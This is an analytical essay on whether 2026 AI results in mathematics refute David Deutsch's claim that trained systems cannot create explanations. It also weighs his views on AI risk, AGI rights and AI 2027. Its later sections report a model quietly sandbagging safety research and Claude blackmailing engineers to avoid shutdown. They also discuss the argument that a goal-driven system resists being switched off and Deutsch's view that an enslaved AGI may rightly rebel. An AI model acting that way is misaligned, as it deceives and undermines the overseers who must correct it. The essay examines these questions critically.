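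This is much weaker evidence than the Lean checks. It is one person's recollection, a few days old, and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The announcement also came the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though he denies that this explains the timing. A full record of the prompts and replies would show more precisely how much he had to steer Claude. Still, a mathematician has little obvious reason to give away credit for a striking idea in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he admits that he doesn't understand much of the argument, which makes it hard to believe that he supplied all of it.

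The result surprised almost everyone. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude had put the chance of success within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Mowshowitz thinks traders then overcorrected. Within a week, one prediction market rose from 5% to above 50% on whether somebody would resolve P versus NP, the central open problem of computer science, before 2028.

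As of early December 2026, no published response from Deutsch or Hall to any of these results had been found. The results do not meet Altman's test, because none of them concerns quantum gravity and people posed all the problems.

### Evidence outside mathematics

A proof or counterexample is unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics may be weak evidence of ability in research where results can't be checked this way. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested one part of such work, the choice of experiments, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not decide the outcome.

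Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was compared with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and the efficiency of models on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of several human attempts is better than a typical one. But the model was given the goal of each task, and a company that builds models has more reason to train them on AI research than on any other subject.

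But people score 93.1 on a test of visual reasoning called Humanity's Sixth Sense, and the best model scores 53.6. So when AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, the best models were still far behind ordinary people at some kinds of visual reasoning.

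## Whether the results refute the claim

A claim that trained systems can never do something is universal, so by Popper's logic one counterexample refutes it. It doesn't matter that OpenAI's model made no progress on most of its 4,000 problems in October. But people can take Deutsch's argument to mean that trained systems cannot produce new knowledge, that they cannot produce new explanations, or only that they cannot be persons who choose their own problems.

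### Knowledge, explanations and persons

To refute the claim about knowledge, a trained system would have to find something true that nobody knew and that no person supplied. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture seems to qualify. According to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers noted that the model used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but that nobody had credited the solution itself to a human, and he thought nobody should.

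Further evidence comes from a controlled test, the First Proof project, which Tao (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions nobody has posted online, so the AI systems cannot copy the answers. In the second batch, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems.

This need not have troubled Popper. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he imagined a computer printing tables of logarithms, and he counted every figure as knowledge even though nobody would ever look at many of them. Deutsch likewise holds that natural selection puts knowledge into genes without explaining anything. The claim about knowledge is false, but Deutsch's argument does not depend on it.

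The claim about explanations is harder to judge, because people can know that a mathematical statement is true without knowing why. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer can show that they can't by trying every arrangement, but that doesn't explain why. The reason is that each domino covers one black square and one white one, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This argument has reach in Deutsch's sense, because it also settles the question for a board of a million squares, where no computer could finish the search.

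A trained system would refute the claim by producing a new argument of that kind. Some people who work with AI think this already happens. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, writes that the systems he has used produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than impressive calculations. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof that used a method that no human had thought of and that experts believe may have further uses.

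*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, quotes the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who considers the unit distance result real conceptual progress. He says the model introduced some small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature. But Darwin also worked with existing ideas, and Deutsch credits him with a creative step for giving two old words a new meaning.

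The evidence from mathematics, then, is against the claim about explanations. There is less evidence from natural science, and some of it favours Deutsch. In July 2026 Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravitation. It produced a different law for each system, and each law had its own errors.

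No result has yet refuted the claim about persons. To refute it, a system would have to take up a problem nobody had set, for reasons its training did not dictate. The closest case came in August, when Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed but the model, in Anthropic's words, "unexpectedly made strides on a related problem". Andrew Sutherland, quoted by TechSpot, took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research and not only solve the problems people give it. Still, an Anthropic employee set the original task and guided the work. Deutsch also thinks nobody can test for disobedience, so it is unclear whether he would accept any result as a refutation.

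### Popper's rule against ad hoc rescue

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier saved the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within about a degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier's assumption was a good one because Galle might have found nothing. If Le Verrier had added that the planet was invisible, no telescope could have shown he was wrong.

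Popper noted in *Conjectures and Refutations* that people can always save a theory in trouble by adding an assumption or reinterpreting the theory. He thought doing this only to escape refutation lowers a theory's scientific status, and he accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory more testable. A defence of Deutsch therefore looks better if somebody stated it before the results and it still rules something out. It should also not imply that creative people are uncreative.

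### Who chose the problem and steered the search

Thomas argued in 2025 that much of a language model's apparent intelligence comes from its user, so this defence was not invented to explain away the proofs of 2026.

The part about choosing problems fails when applied to people. Supervisors give doctoral students problems, and mathematicians publish lists of open questions for others to solve. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, recalls that Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem that he had tried to solve for many years. Her solution was creative even though the problem was not new. Choosing a good problem may be a separate talent that matters for the claim about persons, but people often create explanations without it.

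A better objection is that people steered the models, and it applies most strongly to the most famous result, the Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine says that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, repeats the mathematician Steven Strogatz's description of Alpöge and Claude as "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Deutsch could fairly say that he did not have this kind of case in mind when he said a proof would show he was wrong. But he had also predicted that chatbots would not prove "anything like it", and people steered some of the other results much less.

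Liam Price, who got the proof that Scientific American describes, is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics. He could choose a problem, but he is unlikely to have led ChatGPT to a method that specialists had missed for 60 years. In October, OpenAI's model received most of its problems in a single prompt. In *Math 2.0*, lecture slides from that month, Tao (2026) says that people increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions to open problems this way.

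If the users supplied the ideas, results should have become rarer as less expert people used the models. This defence is therefore testable, as Popper wanted, and the evidence so far is against it.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, said of the Riemann proof that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". A defender of Deutsch can add that his argument always allowed for a system that finds truths without finding the reasons for them.

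Mathematicians and philosophers drew this distinction long before language models existed. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) traces it through Wittgenstein, who thought people must be able to survey a proof, to the dispute over the four-colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a long list of cases and had a computer check them. Nobody could realistically read the whole proof. In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. He argued that mathematicians would still need proofs, because proofs contain methods and connections that are useful elsewhere.

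The objection also predates the Riemann proof. Tao warned in August that a computer might soon confirm the proof of a major theorem without anybody being able to explain it. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting others to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects AI to speed up the early stages so much that proofs pile up before the later ones. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), published four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, distinguishes logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which shows people what makes a statement true. In De Toffoli and Duede's view, OpenAI had produced an answer but not a solution.

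These writers were asking what mathematics is for, and most of what they say can be true even if AI systems are highly creative. In early September, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. That would be a loss to the field, but it would not show that the solution contained no new ideas. Sahai wants society to train many more mathematicians so that people can understand what AI systems discover, which would make little sense if the discoveries contained nothing to understand.

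The objection fails as a defence of Deutsch, because an explanation can exist before anyone has understood it. Cohn says that AI systems often produce "math slop", meaning cryptic, messy and badly motivated proofs, but that it may contain novel and important ideas. He also mentions Shinichi Mochizuki, whose supposed proof of the ABC conjecture other mathematicians have been unable to follow. Their doubts about the proof have not led them to doubt that Mochizuki can think. The objection is especially hard for a follower of Popper to make, because Popper insisted that the contents of a book do not depend on anyone reading it.

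The four-colour proof also fails the readability test, although Appel and Haken needed original ideas to reduce infinitely many maps to a finite list. Their ideas were in the part that people could read, so the unreadable parts of an AI proof could still be only a brute search. The chain of theta lifts that Claude helped to devise for the Riemann proof suggests otherwise, but nobody will know how much of the rest explains anything until people have understood it.

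The objection applies to only some of the results. Tao (2026) ranked the three announcements of 20 November by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as Lean code. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable and its strategy broadly clear, though it needed more work. The Euler paper, also written with heavy AI assistance, gave a proof that people could read. After a related result in September, Tao reported that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone.

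### A fixed standard of success

Deutsch has granted since 2012 that a program can do very well at a task with a testable goal. Mathematics has such a goal, since a computer can check a proof. Tao thinks this is one reason AI companies have made so much progress in mathematics, along with its huge literature and the fact that proofs need no experiments. He says current AI does much worse at tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or lack data. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which startled expert Go players. The move was original, but AlphaGo made it in a game with fixed rules.

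This defence is much older than the results, but Deutsch can't easily use it here. He knew that people can check proofs when he named the Riemann hypothesis as something chatbots would not prove. Someone who never made that prediction could use the defence more easily.

Human mathematicians work to the same standard, and it would be strange to call Andrew Wiles less creative because referees could check his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The standard also provides no method for finding a proof. A chess program can estimate who is winning halfway through a game, but a proof checker can only confirm that each completed step is valid, not whether the steps will help reach a proof.

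Some parts of mathematics lack a fixed standard. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, who imagined working beside an oracle that could settle any statement but could not make definitions. A program can check whether a proof uses a definition correctly, but not whether the definition was worth making. If this defence is right, AI systems should be much worse at inventing concepts than at proving theorems, and worst of all in sciences where people disagree about what counts as a good explanation. Physics before Einstein is a good place to test this prediction.

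### A model that has read nothing after 1904

Suppose engineers train a language model only on text from before 1905 and ask it about the electrodynamics of moving bodies, the subject of Einstein's first paper on relativity. That paper begins with a magnet and a coil of wire. In the theory of the time, a moving magnet creates an electric field that drives a current through the coil. If the coil moves instead, there is no electric field, and a magnetic force on the charges in the wire drives the current. Yet the current is the same in both cases if the relative motion is the same, so it seemed odd that physicists needed two explanations.

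Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the necessary formulas by 1904. A metre rod moving at 60% of the speed of light should measure 80 centimetres, because √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Lorentz thought that the rod shrank as it moved through the ether, a medium that supposedly filled space. Einstein derived the same factor by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that everyone measures the same speed for light. He did not need the ether, and he concluded that observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time.

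A model that wrote down the factor 0.8 would only have repeated Lorentz. Any score based on measurements would be the same for both theories, so training on it could not have favoured Einstein's. To pass, the model would have to work out that the theory did not need the ether and say what should replace it. The training text would contain some of the ideas it needed, because Henri Poincaré had already questioned absolute time in print, but Einstein had also read Poincaré.

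The experimenter could easily help the model too much. An experimenter who asks about moving magnets has already told the model which puzzle is worth pursuing. If a physicist then reads 10,000 answers and picks the one that sounds like Einstein, the physicist has supplied the criticism. In a fair test, the model would choose its own best answer and defend it against Lorentz's. If it passed, that would refute the claim about explanations in physics as well as in mathematics. It would not refute the claim about persons, because someone else would have asked the question.

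### Experiments with historical models

Several groups have started to build such models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in February 2026 testing whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could rediscover general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, the model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

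Hla described phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But 张 reports that it did not develop the idea, failed most of the time, and mostly imitated the wording of old physics texts. Deutsch would expect this failure, but so would anyone who knew that the model was small and had less than a hundredth of the text that a modern one learns from. The result therefore does little to separate his explanation from a shortage of data.

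Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. That text contained nothing about digital computers, but after seeing some examples of Python functions, the model could write a few correct new ones. However, 张 reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because historical archives contain misdated documents and scanning errors. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their 54 billion tokens extensively by date, then used 2,344 historical events to test both the model's knowledge and how well it kept to the cutoff.

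A modern model's training data already explains relativity, so its account of the theory shows little about whether it could have found it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this problem. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival accounts of the same findings and asked which one reinterpreted the findings, as Einstein reinterpreted Lorentz's formulas. They used three historical cases and two invented ones.

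| Information given to the model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Real names | 87% |
| Names disguised, measures of fit included | 48% |
| Names disguised, measures of fit left out | 53% |

Guessing would have scored 50%. With the names disguised, the model still got relativity right every time, because the square-root factor is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. So the model seems to have relied on memorised history. This counts against small models that produce fluent text about Einstein, but physicists might also struggle with a page of renamed symbols, and much larger models might do better.

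*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested models on results in materials science and genomics that appeared after their training data ended. It relates a model's ability to discover new facts to the share of facts that occur only once in its training data. Ecologists reason similarly that if 10 of the first 100 birds someone sees belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a 10% chance of belonging to a new species. But the researchers counted a discovery only when the model produced exactly the right output, so the results are evidence about new knowledge, not new explanations.

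The test has a mathematical version with a clear standard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the product x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… When this is multiplied out, the number in front of xᵖ, for any prime p, should never exceed 2p^5.5 in size. For p = 3, the number is 252 and the limit is about 842. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 using a large body of modern geometry with no apparent connection to the elementary statement, so a prover might have to invent a theory of its own to succeed.

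The results therefore do not refute the defence about fixed standards for natural science. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) stated a version of that defence in January, before most of the year's results. Zahavy argues that Einstein cannot have created general relativity by generalising from observations, because he had very little data, and that language models are structurally incapable of his leap to new axioms. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly prove theorems once it had the axioms. The new proofs do not refute this view, but they do weaken it, because finding a hard proof also takes guesses that do not follow from the axioms in any obvious way.

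### A thinker's history and motives

In his 2025 reply to Altman, which The Decoder reported, Deutsch linked general intelligence to people having their own stories and choosing their motivations. He made a similar point about disobedience in 2019, so this defence also predates the results.

People can usually recognise a new idea without knowing how its author arrived at it. In 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter full of formulas, mostly without proofs, from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras he had never heard of. Hardy judged from the formulas that Ramanujan was a mathematician of the highest class. Deutsch could answer that Hardy already knew a person had written the letter. But if the same formulas would be creative from a clerk and not from a machine, then something other than the explanation itself determines whether it is creative.

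A history of chosen motives also may not separate people from trained systems as sharply as Deutsch suggests. Alpöge presumably cared about the Riemann hypothesis partly because his teachers and colleagues did. He could have given it up for something else, and it is unclear whether Claude could have done so in the same sense. But the answer would affect whether Claude is a person, not whether it can explain things.

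This defence protects only the claim about persons, but protects it almost completely, since no theorem or theory would count against it. Popper thought people could still discuss untestable theories rationally by asking which problem they solve and whether they solve it better than their rivals. The claim may well be worth discussing on those terms, but someone who defends it this way can no longer use it to predict what trained systems will fail to do.

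### Whether the position has moved

Deutsch's defenders can make a good case that he has not changed his mind. He never denied that programs could outperform people at particular tasks, and he already put explanation ahead of prediction in his 2009 talk. Someone who says today that a proof is not an explanation is repeating that earlier view.

But Deutsch's view was about what programs can achieve as well as what goes on inside them. He thought some achievements were impossible without the ability to explain, and he named one in his remark about the Riemann hypothesis. To his credit, he did what Popper asked of scientists by specifying a result that would count against him.

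Deutsch's defenders can accept that Claude contributed new explanations to the proof, which makes step 4 of the argument false. Or they can say that a system could contribute what Claude did without creating any explanations, but then proving great theorems is no longer a sign of the ability Deutsch was writing about. Popper's rule allows the second response if they replace the failed prediction with another risky one. Deutsch has partly done this by agreeing that a theory of quantum gravity would be convincing, but he has not yet explained why such a theory should be beyond trained systems when the Riemann hypothesis was not.

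## Which systems risk arguments should be about

If no trained system can become a general intelligence, people who fear that a language model will escape human control are worrying about the wrong kind of program. Deutsch regards today's systems as tools and still sees dangers in them, which he attributes to the people who use them. He thinks a real AGI would be a person and could do harm for the same reasons as other people.

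### Tools and their users

In the conversation that Walker published, Deutsch said that making today's AI safe is the same kind of problem as making driverless cars safe. The public argues about a standard, such as killing a tenth as many people as human drivers do, and engineers then build cars that meet it.

This is realistic for cars. If human drivers kill one person every 100 million miles, the tenfold standard allows one death every billion miles. A company could be about 95% confident of meeting it once its cars had driven three billion miles without killing anyone. But the method only works for accidents that are small and frequent enough to count, so nobody could use it to set a standard for AI-designed epidemics. Pinker suggested that someone might use AI to engineer a virus, and said we don't know whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers. Deutsch agreed. In *Surviving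 the Cosmos* (2016), he had already told the podcaster Sam Harris that in some ways people need only misuse knowledge once to end the whole human project.

So someone who accepts the tool view still has reason to worry about a catastrophe, but will ask who has access to a model and what it could help them do. Deutsch sees little point yet in studying the safety of AGI itself. When Walker cited an estimate that there are 300 AI researchers for every person working on AGI safety, Deutsch compared the safety researchers to people working on starship safety, who can't do much while nobody knows how starships will work.

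### Rights instead of control

Deutsch's case against controlling an AGI starts from his theory that all thinking must work by conjecture and criticism. If this is right, people and AGIs do not differ in any morally important way. In the 2012 essay reproduced by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he said that it would be racist to favour carbon brains over silicon ones, and that depriving a running AGI of its computer would be murder, or at least false imprisonment. The argument does not apply to existing software, and in 2019 Deutsch wrote that giving Siri humiliating tasks might be weird but would not harm it.

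Deutsch thinks an AGI built to serve its makers would be a slave and would be entitled to rebel. On this view, makers who try to prevent danger by keeping an AGI in service would cause that danger. Deutsch told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to cause a disaster, though he guessed that people would not make the mistake of enslaving AGIs.

Pinker did not see why a powerful computer would mind being a slave. Following Hume, he argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. Its makers could set it the problem of finding a new melody or a new cure, and it wouldn't have to want anything else. Deutsch answered that a creative system can't be obedient. A system looking for a way to generate electricity has to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and it needs values to make that choice. If it can't change its values, it will get stuck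 once it has tried everything those values allow.

This is not enough to support Deutsch's conclusion. A doctor can change her mind about every treatment she uses and still want her patients to recover. Deutsch would deny that any aim is permanent, and he reminded Harris that people are born afraid of heights but can learn to enjoy parachuting. The example shows that a mind can revise a deep aversion, but not that other people will welcome the change. An AGI that can reconsider any value can also reconsider the ones it learned from its makers, however well they treated it.

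Deutsch accepts that some AGIs will be criminals. His remedy, which already works fairly well for people, is to give AGIs full rights and raise them as members of an open society, one that tolerates criticism and lets people choose how to live. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be about 80 people in a world of eight billion. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, he again said that AGIs would pose no greater risk than humans.

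A dangerous program, unlike a dangerous child, can be copied. A million copies would be a million individuals with the same intentions, so a rate based on children who grew up separately doesn't apply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that robots with backups couldn't make credible promises because they would have too little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replied that every copy needs hardware, so an AGI would have to share its possessions with its copies, and that courts could fine it. He also denied that people keep their promises mainly out of fear.

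This is a reasonable answer about crime, but it doesn't help with voting. A rich supporter could pay for 200 million copies of one AGI, more than the number of people who vote in an American presidential election. Deutsch asked in 2012 whether identical copies should have one vote or many, and left the question open. An open society would need an answer before it could safely give AGIs the same rights as everyone else.

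### The paperclip maximiser

In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Deutsch thinks such a brilliant machine is unlikely, because forcing a mind towards one goal impairs the creativity it needs to overcome unforeseen difficulties. He cites prehistory, when cultures that allowed no aim except conformity changed almost nothing. He also told Harris that the example rests on the mistaken assumption that a mind must have a fundamental goal that nothing can change. He thinks morality is a kind of knowledge that people improve by correcting errors.

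The comparison with prehistory is weak. Deutsch says those cultures suppressed new ideas of every kind, whereas a paperclip maximiser would be free to pursue any idea that led to more paperclips. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and that focus did not stop him from being creative. Unlike the maximiser, Wiles could have given up his goal. Deutsch may be right that a mind that can't change its goal will eventually get stuck, but it could do a lot of damage before then.

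Harris asked Deutsch whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge prevents people from building the nightmare scenario, and Deutsch said no. He described the good outcome as "what is available to us if we play our cards right", which is a much weaker claim than his argument that nothing can be qualitatively above human understanding.

Harris also worried about speed, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would fit about 20,000 years of thought into a week. Deutsch answered that slower versions would come first, which would give people time to speed up their own brains. Harris wondered what would happen if brain implants turned out to be harder to build than AGI.

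Critical rationalists also disagree about how much faster thinking would help. In a discussion that Deep Dish reproduces, Masrani argued that even a very fast thinker has to wait for experiments, for example to find out why people sleep. If experiments take up nine months of a one-year project, instant thinking only shortens the project to nine months. Chugg replied that most creative work still happens inside people's heads, where speed makes a great difference. The blogger sided with Chugg, because anyone who agrees with Popper that conjecture is important should expect a fast thinker to get a long way between experiments, and in mathematics it might not need any. The blogger still thinks an AGI would be a universal explainer like us, but now hopes that people will build very capable tools and, at least for now, fail to build an AGI.

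### Hall and AI 2027

Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* describes AI 2027 as a detailed narrative prediction of the next few years of AI development. The scenario ends with superhuman agents that could take control from humanity. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Hall criticised the scenario in a long series of videos.

The anonymous EA Forum author who likened larger models to spontaneous generation borrowed many examples from Hall's series. For about a decade after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, this author had considered AI the greatest threat to humanity, but Deutsch's work changed their mind. Their case against AI 2027 goes roughly like this:

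1. The scenario depends on future discoveries, which nobody can predict. Admitting that the dates may be wrong does not help, because it still assumes that the discoveries are coming.
2. Larger language models get better at finding patterns, but this does not turn them into universal explainers.
3. A real AGI would be a person, so people should cooperate with it. Confining it would create the conflict they fear.
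4. Moral progress goes with intellectual progress, so a mind that understood physics better than people do should also understand why murder is wrong.

The author expects AI to keep automating narrow tasks without causing lasting unemployment. *AGI Isn't Close*, a competition essay posted on the same forum, also draws on Popper and Deutsch and calls all fear of AGI unnecessary.

One commenter saw no evidence that language models can't create explanatory theories, and noted that engineers had built programs that use language and prove mathematical conjectures without knowing how people do these things. Another replied that no language model had yet produced such a theory. The mathematical results of 2026 have made that reply harder to defend, at least if a new kind of proof can count as an explanation.

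A sympathetic commenter preferred Deutsch's ideas to the usual case for AI risk but pointed out that they were still conjectures. The commenter had found very little discussion of Deutsch's book by academic philosophers. The commenter also objected to the author's suggestion, taken from Hall, that the people behind AI 2027 had cynical motives for recommending regulation. The author agreed and revised the post.

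The fourth step is the weakest. A reader of Deep Dish who teaches psychology at Cornell pointed out that people criticise one another's tastes without ever agreeing on their favourite music, and saw no reason why criticism must make their values converge. Even if there are moral truths for a mind to discover, it could know that murder is wrong and still commit murder, as many human murderers do.

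### Predicting discoveries

The first step comes from Popper, who originally directed it at Marxists and others who claimed to foresee the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A society therefore can't predict its own future knowledge, or a history that depends on that knowledge. To predict in 1920 that doctors would cure infections with a substance from a mould, someone would have had to know already that the mould kills bacteria, which is what Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928.

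Popper accepted predictions of eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, unlike human history. He also warned against confusing trends with laws. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so on its own it can't support an unconditional forecast.

This argument applies to the content of a discovery but not to every forecast about discoveries. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project didn't know the sequence of the human genome, but they expected to have it within 15 years, and they finished in 2003. When a commenter on the forum post cited superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, another answered that none of them had ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery. Both can be right. AI 2027 mostly forecasts what AI systems will be able to do and when, which doesn't require describing the algorithms in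 advance.

These forecasts may still be wrong, especially if the systems they describe need an idea that nobody has had yet. But because they give dates, events can show them to be false, as Popper thought should be possible for a serious claim. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021 and has since compared it with what happened.

Popper's argument that nobody can predict future discoveries also applies to forecasts that Deutsch's followers like, such as the forecast that people will never discover how to train a universal explainer. The commenter who mentioned superforecasters added that someone who thinks prediction is impossible can't also be confident that a superintelligent AI would be safe.

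Deutsch's followers could answer that they are stating a prohibition rather than a forecast, but a prohibition needs a well-tested law behind it. Physicists can say that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, without foreseeing future inventions, because the conservation of energy rules out all such machines. Deutsch has no comparable law for training, and he himself has said that proving anything about AGI would require a theory of it.

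Deutsch also refuses to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. He told Pinker that the number would describe only somebody's state of mind, and that the question is a trap because anyone who answers "one in a million" has lost the argument, since even a tiny chance of an infinite loss seems to justify any precaution. That follows only if the loss is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify a large but limited effort. Pinker thought such estimates could be useful, and noted that forecasters who use them do better than pundits who don't.

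Ignorance of the future does not justify complacency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper concluded from it that governments should pursue one specific goal at a time, so that they can notice unintended effects and correct them. For AI, this would favour small steps that developers can reverse, and count against releasing a powerful model for anyone to download, because nobody can take it back.

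### Harm without a person

Another objection is that AI could be dangerous even if everything Deutsch says about persons is true. A system that is good enough at the steps leading to a catastrophe can cause one whether or not it understands anything. One reader of Deep Dish argued that an AI that behaves like a superintelligent agent is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. Another worried about models that make it easier to engineer a deadly pathogen, which requires no intent or creativity from the model. Harris imagined a system that is better than people at everything, as chess programs are at chess, and has no more inner life than a chess program. Such a system could not be cruel or resent being a slave. But if it pursued a goal, it would tend to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Treating it well would make no difference, because it would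 have no experiences.

Deep Dish answers that language models aren't agents, because their parameters are frozen, each conversation soon ends and they can't act on the world. But developers can change all of this by giving a model memory, tools and a long task. For example, OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours.

Deutsch has a better reply. If a system can't create explanations, people will eventually do something it can't cope with, and then they will win. But the history of smallpox shows how long that can take. The virus can't create explanations, though in Deutsch's terms its genes contain knowledge of how to infect people. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. People did win, but the announcement that the disease was gone came only in 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination.

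### The arrival of an AGI

Deutsch believes that "just a single idea" may separate programmers from AGI, which makes his comparison with starships less reassuring. A starship would take years to build, and engineers could study its dangers along the way. But somebody could have the missing idea tomorrow and run the program on existing computers.

He told Pinker that when people are on the brink of discovering AGI, it will be imperative to change the law, including education law, so that AGIs don't become enemies of civilisation. But if the ability arrives in a single jump, nobody may know that they are on the brink. In 2012 he said that the philosophical progress people need in order to live with AGIs is also necessary for creating one, which is a reason to think they would be ready anyway. That may be true of understanding creativity, but it is hard to see how understanding creativity would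 help a parliament decide whether identical copies of an AGI should each have a vote.

People who accept his view have reason to work on these questions before there is any sign of AGI. If he is right, the work would be quite different from most AI safety research today, because it would be mainly about law and education.

### Disobedience in current models

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Departing from instructions does not by itself make this disobedience in Deutsch's sense. He did not count ChatGPT's mistakes with his picture of Socrates as disobedience.

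A program is disobedient in his sense if it chooses its ideas by its own criteria and can criticise those criteria. If the model worked badly because it objected to the tasks, it might have been disobedient in this sense. It might instead have been reproducing a pattern learned from its training text, that reluctant people do poor work.

Researchers could look for evidence by arguing with the model. If they gave it a good reason to think a task was harmless, and it changed its behaviour on that task and on related ones they had not mentioned, that would look more like judgement than habit. Deutsch, who thinks nobody can test for disobedience, would probably not be convinced. But a laboratory that relies on the model for safety research has a problem on either interpretation, and deciding whether the model is a person would not solve it.

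Deep Dish takes a more relaxed view of an earlier test in which Claude blackmailed engineers who were threatening to shut it down. The blogger says that the researchers had prompted Claude to play a part, and that "Claude happily dies billions of times a day". That is a good reason not to infer a survival instinct, but a program playing the same part with access to an engineer's real emails could still harm the engineer.

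### If the claim is right, partly right or wrong

What people should do about AI risk depends on how much of the claim that machine learning cannot produce general intelligence is true. Trained systems may be unable to create explanations, able to create them without being persons, or able to become persons.

| The claim is | Safety work | Forecasting | Treatment of trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
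| Right | Prevent accidents and misuse; prepare laws for a future AGI | Better models say nothing about when AGI will arrive | As tools |
| Right only about persons | Control systems that may outdo people at research | Trends in ability matter; personhood doesn't | As tools, however able they are |
| Wrong | Control systems that may also have rights | Better models may be a step towards new persons | Possibly as persons |

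If the claim is right, research on making language models pursue the aims people intend is ordinary engineering that makes products safer. It does not prepare people for an AGI, which would have to be persuaded like any other person. People would also have to avoid giving rights to software that only sounds like a person. Pinker mentioned Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after saying the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

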